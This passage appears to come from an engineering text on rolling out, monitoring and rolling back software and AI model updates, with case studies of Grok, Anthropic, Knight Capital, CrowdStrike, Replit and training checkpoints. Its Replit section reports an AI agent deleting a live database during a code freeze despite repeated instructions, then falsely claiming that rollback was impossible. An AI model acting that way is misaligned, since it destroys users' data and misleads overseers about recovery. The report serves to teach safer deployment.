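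In *shadow running*, the new version receives copies of real requests, but customers see only the old version's answers. Engineers can compare the two versions' answers without exposing customers to dangerous ones from the new version. But shadow running needs extra servers, and it can't show how a conversation with the new version would develop, because each customer's next question responds to the old version's answer. With an agent, engineers also have to block or simulate external effects, because a shadow agent with working access to the ordering system would order every medicine a second time.

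A *staged rollout* gives the new version to a small share of customers, often called the *canary* group, and extends it to more only if nothing goes wrong. If 1% of customers get the new version, it handles about 1,800 requests in a busy hour instead of 180,000. This helps only if someone measures the right thing. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, had looked good in a small trial. The group can also be too small, or the trial too short, to include a rare case.

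In a *rolling replacement*, or rolling upgrade, servers leave service one at a time, receive the new version and return. The pharmacy can spare only one server at busy times, since nine can handle 54 requests a second and eight only 48. This method needs little extra hardware, and the engineers can stop halfway. *An Approach for the Automation of IaaS Cloud Upgrade* (2021) describes a controller that responds to errors by replacing the faulty machine or suspending the upgrade. But once five of the ten servers have changed, about half the requests go to the new version, even if no one has checked its answers.

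A *full switch* moves all traffic at once to a second set of servers already running the new version. It temporarily needs twice the hardware, and any fault affects all users immediately. It suits changes that make it unsafe to run both versions together, such as a change in the unit used for doses in a shared database.

A slow rollout limits the harm from a fault in the new version, but it also allows more time for faults that occur only while the old and new versions run together. The right speed depends on which kind of fault the engineers have more reason to expect.

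### When two versions answer the same customer

During a rollout, a customer's first question may go to the old version and the next to the new version, which has to continue a conversation that another model started.

Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, measured the effect of switching models during a conversation, using nine models. One model wrote every answer except the last, a second model wrote the last, and the researchers compared the result with a conversation that the second model had written alone. On a test of instructions that accumulate over three turns, the switch changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The effect was significant at the 5% level in 18 of the 72 pairings, whereas chance alone would produce about four. The largest gain came when GPT-5 nano, a small model,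 took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers think that weaker models benefit from continuing in a format that already follows the instructions.

Most of these handovers were between different companies' models, which is a bigger change than a routine update. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the effect was close to zero on questions about a text passage. But on the instruction test, GPT-5 nano scored about 10 points higher when it took over from either of the larger GPT-5 models, so a handover between models from the same developer can still affect performance.

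The new version may also lack the reasoning behind the old version's answers. In one experiment in *The Handoff Tax* (2026), the receiving model gets the visible conversation without the hidden reasoning and is not told that the model has changed. Suppose the pharmacy's old version looked up a customer's record, saw a blood thinner listed and recommended paracetamol without saying why. If the new version doesn't receive the result of that search, it may agree when the customer asks to take ibuprofen instead.

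*Sticky routing* avoids these handovers by keeping each conversation on the server that began it. The old servers must then keep running until their last conversation ends, and a customer who starts on a faulty server stays on it. Whichever method engineers choose, Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and monitoring the first answers after a switch.

### Requests that are under way

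If a server shuts down in the middle of an answer, the customer gets only part of the answer or an error. To prevent this, engineers *drain* the server, which means they stop sending it new requests and let it finish the ones it has. Container platforms by default allow only seconds for this. If the longest answers take 40 seconds and the server shuts down after 30, every update can cut off those answers, which may be the ones to the hardest questions.

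An agent's request can also remain valid after an update but have a different effect. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, give an example from software that lets agents use GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. If an agent asks this software to create a repository without specifying who may see it, version 1.3 makes the repository public, while version 1.4 makes it private.

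Rolling back software can change what a pending request does, even if the request itself stays the same. Suppose an agent writes a request while version 1.4 is running, and an engineer goes back to version 1.3 before a person approves it. The person approves what looks like a private repository, but the software creates a public one. Kim and Kang reproduced this with a local stand-in for GitHub. When a rolling replacement put version 1.3 on every server, every waiting request created a public repository.

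The agent could have avoided the problem by explicitly asking for a private repository, but the tool description it had read gave it no reason to. An operator can *pin* each waiting request to the version the agent wrote it for, though the request then fails if that version is no longer running. Kim and Kang instead check what each waiting request would do under the replacement version. They tried this on six requests, three of which would have created public repositories. The check blocked those three and let the three harmless ones through, while pinning stopped all six.

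### When a version reads the wrong data

Stored data usually outlasts the software version that wrote it, as with the Mesos checkpoints that lacked an ID field. *Evolving NoSQL Databases Without Downtime* (2015) describes a fix for ordinary databases. Each item has a version tag, and the database converts an old item when a program reads it. If the item is several versions old, it applies the conversions in order. A hospital could use this to convert urgency scores from a five-point to a ten-point scale without stopping its service.

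Language models also store data that no simple rule can convert from one version to another. As a model reads a text, it computes a large set of numbers for each *token*, a word or part of a word. The server keeps these numbers in a *key–value cache* so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. The numbers depend on the model's weights, so a new version computes different numbers for the same text.

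Some services share one such cache among all their servers. Song, Cao and colleagues examined three programs that connect servers to a shared cache (*Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, 2026). All three labelled entries by their text and a rough description of the model, but not by the version of its weights. During a rolling replacement, a new server could therefore load numbers from the old version without an error message.

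To measure the harm, Song and colleagues trained pairs of models to label reviews in opposite ways, then had one model read the other's cache. Accuracy fell from 89% to 75% for the smallest model, but only from 95.7% to 94.3% for the largest, a difference that chance could explain. Successive versions of a real product rarely disagree so completely. When an instruction-trained model read the cache of the base model it was trained from, its accuracy stayed at 94%.

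A related test used four servers, two of which ran the weights at lower numerical precision. When the load balancer spread requests evenly, 10% of them loaded the wrong kind of cache entry. Sticky routing almost eliminated these mix-ups. But a server that starts cold looks up every request in the shared cache, so the risk is greatest when a server joins, which happens repeatedly in a rolling replacement.

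Operators may also reuse the old cache deliberately to save time. Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, found that reuse made the first token of an answer arrive 2.1 to 5.1 times sooner on three sets of questions about long texts. The effect on accuracy depended on the update. On a test of finding one item in a text of 32,000 tokens, an updated Qwen model's accuracy fell from 55% with its own cache to 13% with its predecessor's. An updated DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 31.3% with the old cache, although it missed 13 of the 49 questions that it had answered correctly with its own. A learned conversion of the cache raised accuracy at some text lengths and lowered it at others.

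*LiveLoRA* (2026) calls a running model *version coherent* when its trained add-on weights, its cache and its next-token predictions all belong to one version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system that temporarily gives this up. If the weights change in the middle of an answer, the model finishes the answer with the old cache, and the system recomputes the cache at the next turn. This is easier to justify in training than in a pharmacy, where a customer may act on the answer. The simplest protection for a live service is to include the weight version in the label of every cache entry, as Song and colleagues did, although this requires more storage.

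An agent's memory can return a mix of old and new facts while it is being updated, even when the model stays the same. In *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, Qiu and Chen (2026) updated a memory system while other programs were reading it about 20 times a second. One read returned a passage that placed a person in Seattle and a newer entry that placed the same person in San Francisco. Such conflicts appeared in 1.7% to 2.4% of reads, about seven per update, so the percentage in a real service would depend on how often its memory changes. Reading twice and using the second result did not remove the conflicts, but a lock that kept reads and updates apart did, as did a check that discarded any read during which an update had begun.

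### Why alternating between two sound versions can fail

Two versions can each work properly alone and still fail when a system alternates between them. Suppose the controller of a greenhouse tracks an error of x in temperature and y in humidity. In one step, version 1 changes the errors from (x, y) to (2y, 0), and version 2 changes them to (0, 2x). Written as matrices, the versions are:

A₁ = [[0, 2], [0, 0]]

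A₂ = [[0, 0], [2, 0]]

Version 1 corrects the humidity by heating the air, which leaves a temperature error twice the original humidity error. In the next step there is no humidity error left, so the temperature error goes to zero too. Version 2 does the same with temperature and humidity swapped. Either version alone therefore brings any starting error to zero within two steps.

Now start with a temperature error of 1 and alternate, beginning with version 2:

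| Step | Version in control | Errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (1, 0) |
| 1 | Version 2 | (0, 2) |
| 2 | Version 1 | (4, 0) |
| 3 | Version 2 | (0, 8) |
| 4 | Version 1 | (16, 0) |

The error quadruples every two steps because each version leaves the kind of error that the other doubles. If version 1 had acted first, the error would have vanished immediately.

This kind of failure is also easy to miss. If a load balancer chose a version at random for every step, each step would eliminate the error in half of the runs that still had one. After ten steps, only one run in 1,024 would still have an error, but that error would be 1,024 times its original size. An engineer who watched 50 runs would probably see all of them settle.

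*Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) reviews the mathematics of systems like the greenhouse. The greenhouse example shows that alternation can cause a failure, but not that it often does. A chatbot's behaviour can't be described by two numbers, and there is no comparable calculation for it. The example applies most directly where a model repeatedly adjusts something and then measures it, such as a robot's position or a warehouse's stock.

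### Remedies from control engineering

A system that switches between stable controllers stays stable if it switches slowly enough. The minimum interval between switches is the *dwell time*. In the greenhouse, two steps are enough, because either version removes the whole error in that time. In an online service, the interval should at least last until the effects of the previous switch, such as a backlog or a half-empty cache, have passed.

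A dwell time could also delay the withdrawal of a dangerous version. A sensible rule would allow rollback from a new version at any time but require a wait before redeploying it.

Another remedy is to match the old and new controllers' outputs at the moment of handover. *Self Balancing Control Stations*, a training text on nuclear power, explains that switching directly between automatic and manual control can make a valve jump to a new position, which can cause large swings in the process and damage the valve. The operator therefore adjusts the manual setting until a meter shows that it matches the automatic one before switching. In MathWorks' *Bumpless Control Transfer*, the waiting controller does this automatically by tracking the active controller's output. Matching the outputs prevents a jolt at handover but doesn't show that the new controller will behave well afterwards.

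The *Simplex* design deals with a new controller that turns out to be faulty. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) developed it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* for factories and military systems that had to keep running during upgrades. Many such systems ran the same program on several computers and followed the majority, which created what Sha and colleagues call the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new program has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the correct one.

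With Simplex, a new controller runs the machine while a simple, trusted one stands by. The system checks whether the machine stays within safe limits, rather than whether the computers agree. If the machine exceeds those limits, the trusted controller takes over. The new controller can have any number of programming errors, provided that the trusted one takes over in time.

Sha and colleagues replace a component in stages:

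1. Start the new component.
2. Give it current inputs and any stored state, and monitor its output without using it.
3. Wait for the output to settle.
4. Turn off the old component's output and turn on the new one's.

The system replaces several components together by waiting until all of them have settled, then switching them at the same moment. If any switch fails, it can automatically return to the old set. In a demonstration, the developers let audience members put bugs into a program that was balancing an upright pendulum, and they report that the control never got worse.

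In the original design, the trusted controller stays in control once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) adapts the idea to learned controllers and adds a way to return control to them.

Simplex needs a trusted controller that can do at least the safe minimum, and a way to detect danger early enough. Sha and colleagues proved that, with three computers, the other two replace a misbehaving one within two sampling periods of its error becoming detectable. If the slowest computer takes a reading every 50 milliseconds, the machine must be able to survive a tenth of a second of bad control. Simplex suits robots much better than chatbots like the pharmacy's. The pharmacy has an adequate fallback in a message that tells customers to telephone a pharmacist, but no sensor measures whether an answer about a dose is misleading.

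### Grok and the outdated instructions

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code that feeds into Grok restored outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7. These included instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to worry about giving offence, and Grok echoed the extremism in threads with extremist posts.

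xAI noticed the replies on the morning of July 8, but the update was live for 16 hours in all before the company disabled the chatbot. Its engineers identified the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, then removed the old code and began publishing Grok's system prompt.

This is the company's own account, and the published statement doesn't explain why outdated instructions were still stored where an update could load them. If the account is right, the engineers could have caught the fault by comparing the complete instructions the model received before and after the update, without evaluating any answers. A staged rollout would also have reduced the number of people who saw the replies.

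### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Between August and early September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published that September, explains why the faults took so long to find.

On August 5, about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that lets the model take in much longer texts. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more ordinary requests to those servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. Reversing that change would have reduced the damage without removing its cause, a fault that was already 24 days old when the change was made.

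Routing was sticky, so a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to stay there for the rest of the conversation, while other users noticed nothing. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

On August 25 a wrong setting on one type of chip caused a separate fault. Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or made obvious errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change to the setting on September 2.

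The remaining fault involved the same type of chip. In December 2024, engineers found that the chip's software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they replaced the workaround with what they believed was a proper fix. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the *compiler*, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Once it was removed, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results. The bug appeared only with certain models and batch sizes, and its behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation.

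Removing the workaround in a separate release, after the fix had run for a while, would have made the cause easier to find, because the trouble would have started only when the workaround was removed.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to canary groups first. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The company said it would start running quality tests continuously on its live systems. This matters for routing faults because a test that connects directly to a correctly configured server can't detect that customers are reaching a different one.

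### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long Claude reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Faster, but users found it less intelligent |
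| Clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetful and repetitive |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 | Worse at coding |

The lower reasoning default and the clearing of old reasoning overlapped for 12 days. Because each change affected different users on different dates, the complaints looked like signs of a general decline with no single cause.

The memory fault was the only one of the three that came from a programming error. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's reasoning in the conversation so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic wanted to clear the older reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour, to make resuming cheaper, but the code cleared it at every turn for the rest of the session. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the code cleared even the reasoning for the current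 task. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing the work.

The change passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in stale sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code and related code. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

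The instruction to be brief limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and normally to 100 words in its final response. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When engineers later removed instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic has since promised to test each model more widely whenever it changes these instructions, and wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public. For changes that might make Claude less capable, it will also add gradual rollouts and *soak periods*, during which a change runs for some time before the company rolls it out further.

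### How many trials reveal a rare fault

If a fault affects a share p of requests, the chance that n independent trials include at least one affected request is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For the 0.8% of requests that Anthropic misrouted at first, p is 0.008:

| Trials | Chance of at least one affected request |
|---|---|
| 50 | 33% |
| 373 | 95% |
| 500 | 98% |

An engineer who checks 50 answers by hand will therefore probably miss such a fault altogether, while 500 trials will almost certainly include it.

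Even 500 trials can give much less protection than the table suggests. Under sticky routing, each conversation stays on one server, so its requests aren't independent. If the 500 requests come from 10 conversations, they amount to only 10 trials, and the chance of catching the fault falls to 8%. The tester also has to recognise the fault. If only one affected answer in ten is visibly wrong, the chance of catching the fault in 500 independent trials is 33%.

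A model's ordinary mistakes make a fault even harder to recognize. Suppose 5% of answers are poor when everything works, and half are poor when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate of poor answers rises only from 5% to 5.4%. By the earlier formula for comparing two versions on separate sets of cases, a test would need about 59,000 requests from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If 16% are misrouted, the rate rises to 12.2%, and about 230 requests from each period are enough. The rates of poor answers are invented, but the difference in sample size may explain why Anthropic struggled to tell the early reports from normal variation.

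Tests cannot find a fault if they leave out the state that triggers it, no matter how many are run. Even a million tests on fresh sessions would not find Claude Code's memory fault. A trial can also be too short for the triggering state to occur. In a 45-minute canary trial, no session that began during the trial can have been idle for an hour, however many users take part.

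## Rolling back to an earlier version

Restoring the earlier version is the obvious remedy when an update causes trouble, but a rollback is another transition, usually made in a hurry. The old version then has to work with whatever the new one changed in the meantime.

### Roll back, patch or switch off

Suppose the pharmacy's engineers find that a chatbot update they just released sometimes gives dangerous dosing advice. They can roll back, keep the new version running while they write a patch, or switch the chatbot off and ask customers to call.

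A rollback is attractive because nobody has to understand the fault first. It requires an earlier version that the team knows to be good, which isn't always the previous one. Amazon Web Services' *Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* advises teams to designate a known-good version explicitly, because the previous one may be only an hour old. For an agent, that version includes its instructions and tool permissions. The old version must also be able to read data stored since the update, and engineers need a working way to deliver it to every machine. Rolling back also removes any fixes that the update brought.

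A patch keeps those fixes, but the fault continues to do harm while engineers find the cause and write and test a correction. If the fault appears in only one region, they may be able to treat regions differently. AWS suggests that after rolling back in one region, engineers consider doing the same wherever else the fault might appear, or wait for a corrected release if the problem seems local.

Switching off requires a fallback and a switch built beforehand. A *feature flag* is a setting that turns one function on or off. AWS notes that engineers can use one to withdraw a function without rolling back the release. With a flag for questions about doses, engineers could turn off those answers while the chatbot kept answering questions about opening hours.

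The engineers can compare the options by estimating the harm each would do before the patch is ready. In this invented case, they assume that:

- The new version gives 6 dangerous answers an hour, and the old version gave 1.
- Without the chatbot, some customers guess instead of telephoning, which does as much harm as 3 dangerous answers an hour.
- A tested patch will take 24 hours.
- A rollback takes an hour, during which the new version keeps running. It has a 10% chance of damaging stored data, which would do as much harm as 100 dangerous answers.
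- The old version has a security hole that the update closed. The engineers expect one break-in per 1,000 hours, each as harmful as 1,000 dangerous answers.

| Option | Calculation | Expected harm, in dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the new version until the patch is ready | 24 × 6 | 144 |
| Switch the chatbot off | 24 × 3 | 72 |
| Roll back | 1 × 6 + 23 × (1 + 1) + 10% × 100 | 62 |

Rolling back is best here, but not by much. If the patch took less than 14 hours, switching off would do less harm, because rolling back does less harm per hour but adds a fixed amount however short the wait. If attackers learned of the security hole and the engineers expected a break-in every 100 hours, the figure for rolling back would rise to 269, the worst of the three. The engineers can also switch the chatbot off for the hour that the rollback takes, which reduces the figure from 62 to 59.

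Rolling back a large service may take more than an hour. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o. There is no point in rolling back if a patch would be ready just as soon.

### Why the old version may no longer work

In *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*, Sandeep Pokkunuri of AWS reports that the most common obstacle to a rollback is a change in how programs store or exchange data. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version can't read them. Changing even one number can break connections between servers. If servers signal to each other every five seconds that they are running, and a new version signals every ten, servers on the old version treat the longer gap as a failure and close the connection, during both updates and rollbacks.

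Pokkunuri's remedy is to split such a change into two releases. If the pharmacy wanted to store its customer notes in a new format, the sequence would be:

| Release | Formats it can read | Format it writes | Safe rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | Old | Old | |
| 2. Prepare | Old and new | Old | To release 1 |
| 3. Activate | Old and new | New | To release 2, but not to release 1 |

Pokkunuri's teams usually wait a few days between the second and third releases, to be confident that they won't need the first again. They also check that every server has the second release before they start the third. Many deployment tools report success once a minimum share of servers are healthy, so during an update or rollback of 1,000 servers with a threshold of 98%, 20 could stay on the wrong version unnoticed.

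Language models make incompatible data harder to spot. A conventional program often crashes on a format it doesn't recognise, but a model can produce an answer from almost any text. If the new version wrote its notes in an unfamiliar shorthand, the old version might misread them and still answer confidently. A rollback also leaves the notes in place, so if the faulty version recorded a wrong dose, the old one may repeat it.

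Rolling back to an old version also restores its security holes. Before a rollback, engineers should compare the two releases, including the outside libraries each one uses, to see which fixes they would lose. They can sometimes add a security fix to the old version, but nobody has tested that combination. Old instructions can be as harmful as old code, as Grok's were in July 2025.

All this assumes that the developer controls the copies in use. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can publish a corrected version, but it can't delete the copies that other people have already made. Some users will never hear of the fault, and others will keep the faulty version because they like how it behaves. A developer therefore has to take more care in deciding whether to release open weights, because it can't rely on a rollback afterwards.

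### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million through a faulty software update. The program at fault, a conventional order router with no AI, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. The details come from a settlement order by the US stock market regulator, the SEC, titled *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

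Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on August 1. The code reused a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the code that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on.

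From July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still had its old meaning and started Power Peg. Engineers tried to find the cause while the system kept trading, and in one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Power Peg was still on those servers, so flagged orders now triggered it there too. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades.

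The engineers restored the old code, but orders for the new programme kept arriving with the flag set to "yes". The flag had a different meaning in the old code, which had never handled such orders safely. The rollback needed to stop those orders as well. The staged installation didn't help either, probably because no orders for the programme arrived until the day it began.

Disconnecting the router from the market would have been better. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading, so even a few minutes of diagnosis were very expensive. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

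Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in a similar way. In October 2011 it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices. The company made narrow fixes, including a new line on its recovery checklist, but did not review its controls more broadly.

The same mistake is easy to make with a model and its harness. Suppose the pharmacy's update changes "level 2" from "answer briefly" to "refer to a pharmacist", and the website starts marking questions about overdoses as level 2. If the engineers then restore only the old model and its instructions, the chatbot will give those customers short answers instead of referring them. The engineers have to roll back everything that changed together, or switch off the part that still depends on the change.

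### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software watches for attacks on companies' computers. Falcon contains AI, but the faulty update of July 19, 2024 did not involve it. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the update as a file of rules for recognising suspicious behaviour, separate from the AI. At a U.S. House hearing that September, CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers said that AI had not made the decision to release the update.

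The rules could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program that applied them received only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the mismatch did no harm. One of the new rules required a specific value for it, so the program tried to read the missing item and crashed. Part of Falcon runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, so the whole computer crashed too.

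CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the fault had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices by then.

The correction protected computers that had not yet received the faulty file. It helped much less on computers that already had the file, because Falcon loads early in startup and they could crash again before downloading the correction. Microsoft's *KB5042429* describes the repair. Someone had to start each computer from a USB drive or over a local network, type in a recovery key if the disk was encrypted, and run a script that deleted the file. If a company had 5,000 affected computers and each took 15 minutes, the repairs would take 1,250 hours of work, or more than 60 hours for a team of 20 working without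 a break.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on July 22, and about 99% of its Windows installations were online again by July 29. A rollback plan should therefore estimate the time needed to restore the affected machines as well as the time needed to withdraw the update.

CrowdStrike had sent the rules to all customers at once, although it was more careful with changes to Falcon's own code. Cloudflare made the same distinction before its outage in November 2025. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers delay them, but customers who do so go longer without the latest protection.

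A computer can also be built to recover by itself. Representative Eric Swalwell told the House hearing that after a similar failure in 2007, the security company Symantec developed a way to return a computer to a working state automatically. A robot could likewise keep its previous software on board, along with a small program that updates never change. If the new version failed to start three times, that program would load the old one. This would not help if the new version started normally but then drove badly.

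### Replit, July 2025

The company Replit offers an AI agent that writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. SaaStr reports that the agent had been told eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes.

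Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2025). The agent had direct access to the live data because Replit used one database for both development and real use. The only protection was an instruction not to touch the data, which the agent did not follow.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. Two months earlier, *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) had described a feature that returned an app's code and database together to an earlier point. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost even though it could be restored.

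SaaStr calls the false answer a lie, but also says that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on rollbacks, so the agent may simply have produced a plausible answer. Its explanation that it "panicked" doesn't settle whether it lied, because a model can generate a convincing account of its behaviour without any reliable record of the cause.

Summaries of the case also differ. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with AI-generated text, refers to "permanent data loss". Lemkin's account is better evidence because he was trying to recover the data himself.

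Replit has since separated the development database from the live one and given the agent access to the documentation. The separation protects live data from the agent but complicates a full rollback. According to Replit's current instructions, returning to a checkpoint restores the app's files, the development database and the agent's memory, but never the live database. To return an app and its live data to the same point in time, the owner has to restore the live database, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again.

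Restoring a database to the wrong time can also lose data. Suppose an agent deletes a table at 2:07 p.m. and the owner mistakenly restores the live database to 9 a.m. The table comes back, but five hours of customers' orders disappear, and Replit's system can then restore only to a time before 9 a.m. The owner can avoid this by first opening a read-only view of the database as it stood at 2:06 p.m.

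### Returning a training run to a checkpoint

Developers also roll models back during training. Training adjusts the weights in a long series of *steps*, each based on a batch of examples. The *loss* measures how badly the model predicts those examples. It normally falls over time but sometimes rises suddenly (a *spike*). If a run crashes or a spike does not subside, developers can resume from a checkpoint.

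A training checkpoint has to restore several things together:

| Part | What it records | If it is missing or from another moment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model has learned so far | The run has no valid starting point |
| Optimiser state | Averages that determine how far each weight moves | The first steps may be far too large |
| Step number | The position in the schedule for the learning rate | The model may learn too fast or too slowly |
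| Position in the data | Which examples the model has seen | The model repeats examples or misses some |
| Random seeds | The starting points for shuffling and other random choices | The replay differs from the original run |

The *optimiser* is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. In Adam, a common one, each weight changes by about

−η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate. The *gradient* shows how the loss would change if the weight changed slightly. The optimiser keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and of its square, v. In a settled run, gradients from different batches partly cancel out, so m is small compared with √v. If the ratio is 0.1, the weight moves by a tenth of η. If a team restores the weights but starts the optimiser afresh, Adam calculates both averages from a single gradient. The ratio is then 1 or −1, and the weight moves ten times as far as before.

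Averages from a different point in training cause similar trouble. *COPUS* (2026) reports spikes when the training system switched to larger batches and raised the learning rate to match. For a few steps, the average of the squares still reflected the earlier batches, so the weights moved too far.

The usual response to spikes has changed. *COPUS* recounts that Google saw about 20 spikes while training PaLM, and each time its engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the batch that had triggered the spike. The team behind another early model, OPT, lowered the learning rate before restarting. More recent teams leave a brief spike alone and roll back only for a longer one. *K2-V2* (2025) describes this approach.

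A spike does not always leave damage. *BioMatrix* (2026) describes two biology models whose spikes subsided without intervention. The developers tested checkpoints from before and after each large spike on examples kept out of training, and found practically no difference. But the models had at most 4 billion weights, and the result may not hold for much larger ones.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375B training run in which the standard response to a spike was to resume from the latest checkpoint, though in 40 cases the developers went back further. At one point the run spiked near step 200,520, and the monitoring system resumed it from step 200,500 more than 40 times. Training got past this stretch only after a rollback to step 200,000. The restarts used some 800 steps of computing, at about 20 steps each, while the rollback discarded 500. The checkpoint at step 200,500 may already have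 contained the cause of the spike, or the replay from step 200,000 may have differed slightly and avoided it. In either case, a limit on restarts from the same checkpoint would have saved time.

The latest checkpoint may also be unreadable. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) reports that an error during saving corrupted the checkpoint at step 3,009 in the training of a 120-billion-weight model. The developers resumed from step 2,909, losing only 100 steps because they had kept the earlier copy.

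Rollbacks complicate safety testing because a single run can produce several models with the same step number. Suppose a team tests the model at step 120,000 and finds that it refuses to help with chemical weapons. The next day the loss spikes, so the team goes back to step 110,000, skips some data and trains to step 120,000 again. The second model has different weights, and nobody has tested it. K2-V2's developers likewise reached their final version through a chain of checkpoints and abandoned other branches along the way. A test result from an abandoned branch would not describe the model they released.

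Each safety result should therefore include a hash of the exact weights tested, and the developer should compare it with the hash of the weights before release. *Reversible Foundations* follows a similar rule for its main training result. It reports a loss of 1.78, averaged over the 100 steps up to the released checkpoint, rather than the lowest loss of the run.

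## Restoring an AI agent from saved state

An AI agent restored to a checkpoint from one step earlier may pay a bill twice, because restoring the checkpoint doesn't undo the first payment. By contrast, a training run that goes back 100 steps wastes some computation.

### What agent checkpoints contain

Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems for agents and found that they save three kinds of state: the conversation and workflow, the files the agent works on, and a whole virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. They studied five systems closely. LangGraph and CrewAI are toolkits for building agents, Hermes is a general-purpose agent, Cline is a coding agent, and E2B provides virtual machines for agents to work in.

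| System | What it saves | When it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Conversation, intermediate results, next steps | After each step of the workflow | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Progress, results, the agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Project files | Before changing a file or running a command it recognises as destructive | Most of the conversation, running programs, files over 10 MB |
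| Cline | Project files, matched to a point in the conversation | After file changes and terminal commands | Running programs, files outside the project |
| E2B | Files, memory and running programs | When the developer's code requests it | Anything the framework stores outside the machine |

The timing of saves determines how much work a restored agent repeats. LangGraph repeats every step after the chosen checkpoint. CrewAI skips tasks it has recorded as complete, but with the default setting, a crash near the end of a two-hour task means starting that task again.

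None of these recovery boundaries takes in the outside world, however much of the agent's own state they cover.

### How one payment becomes two

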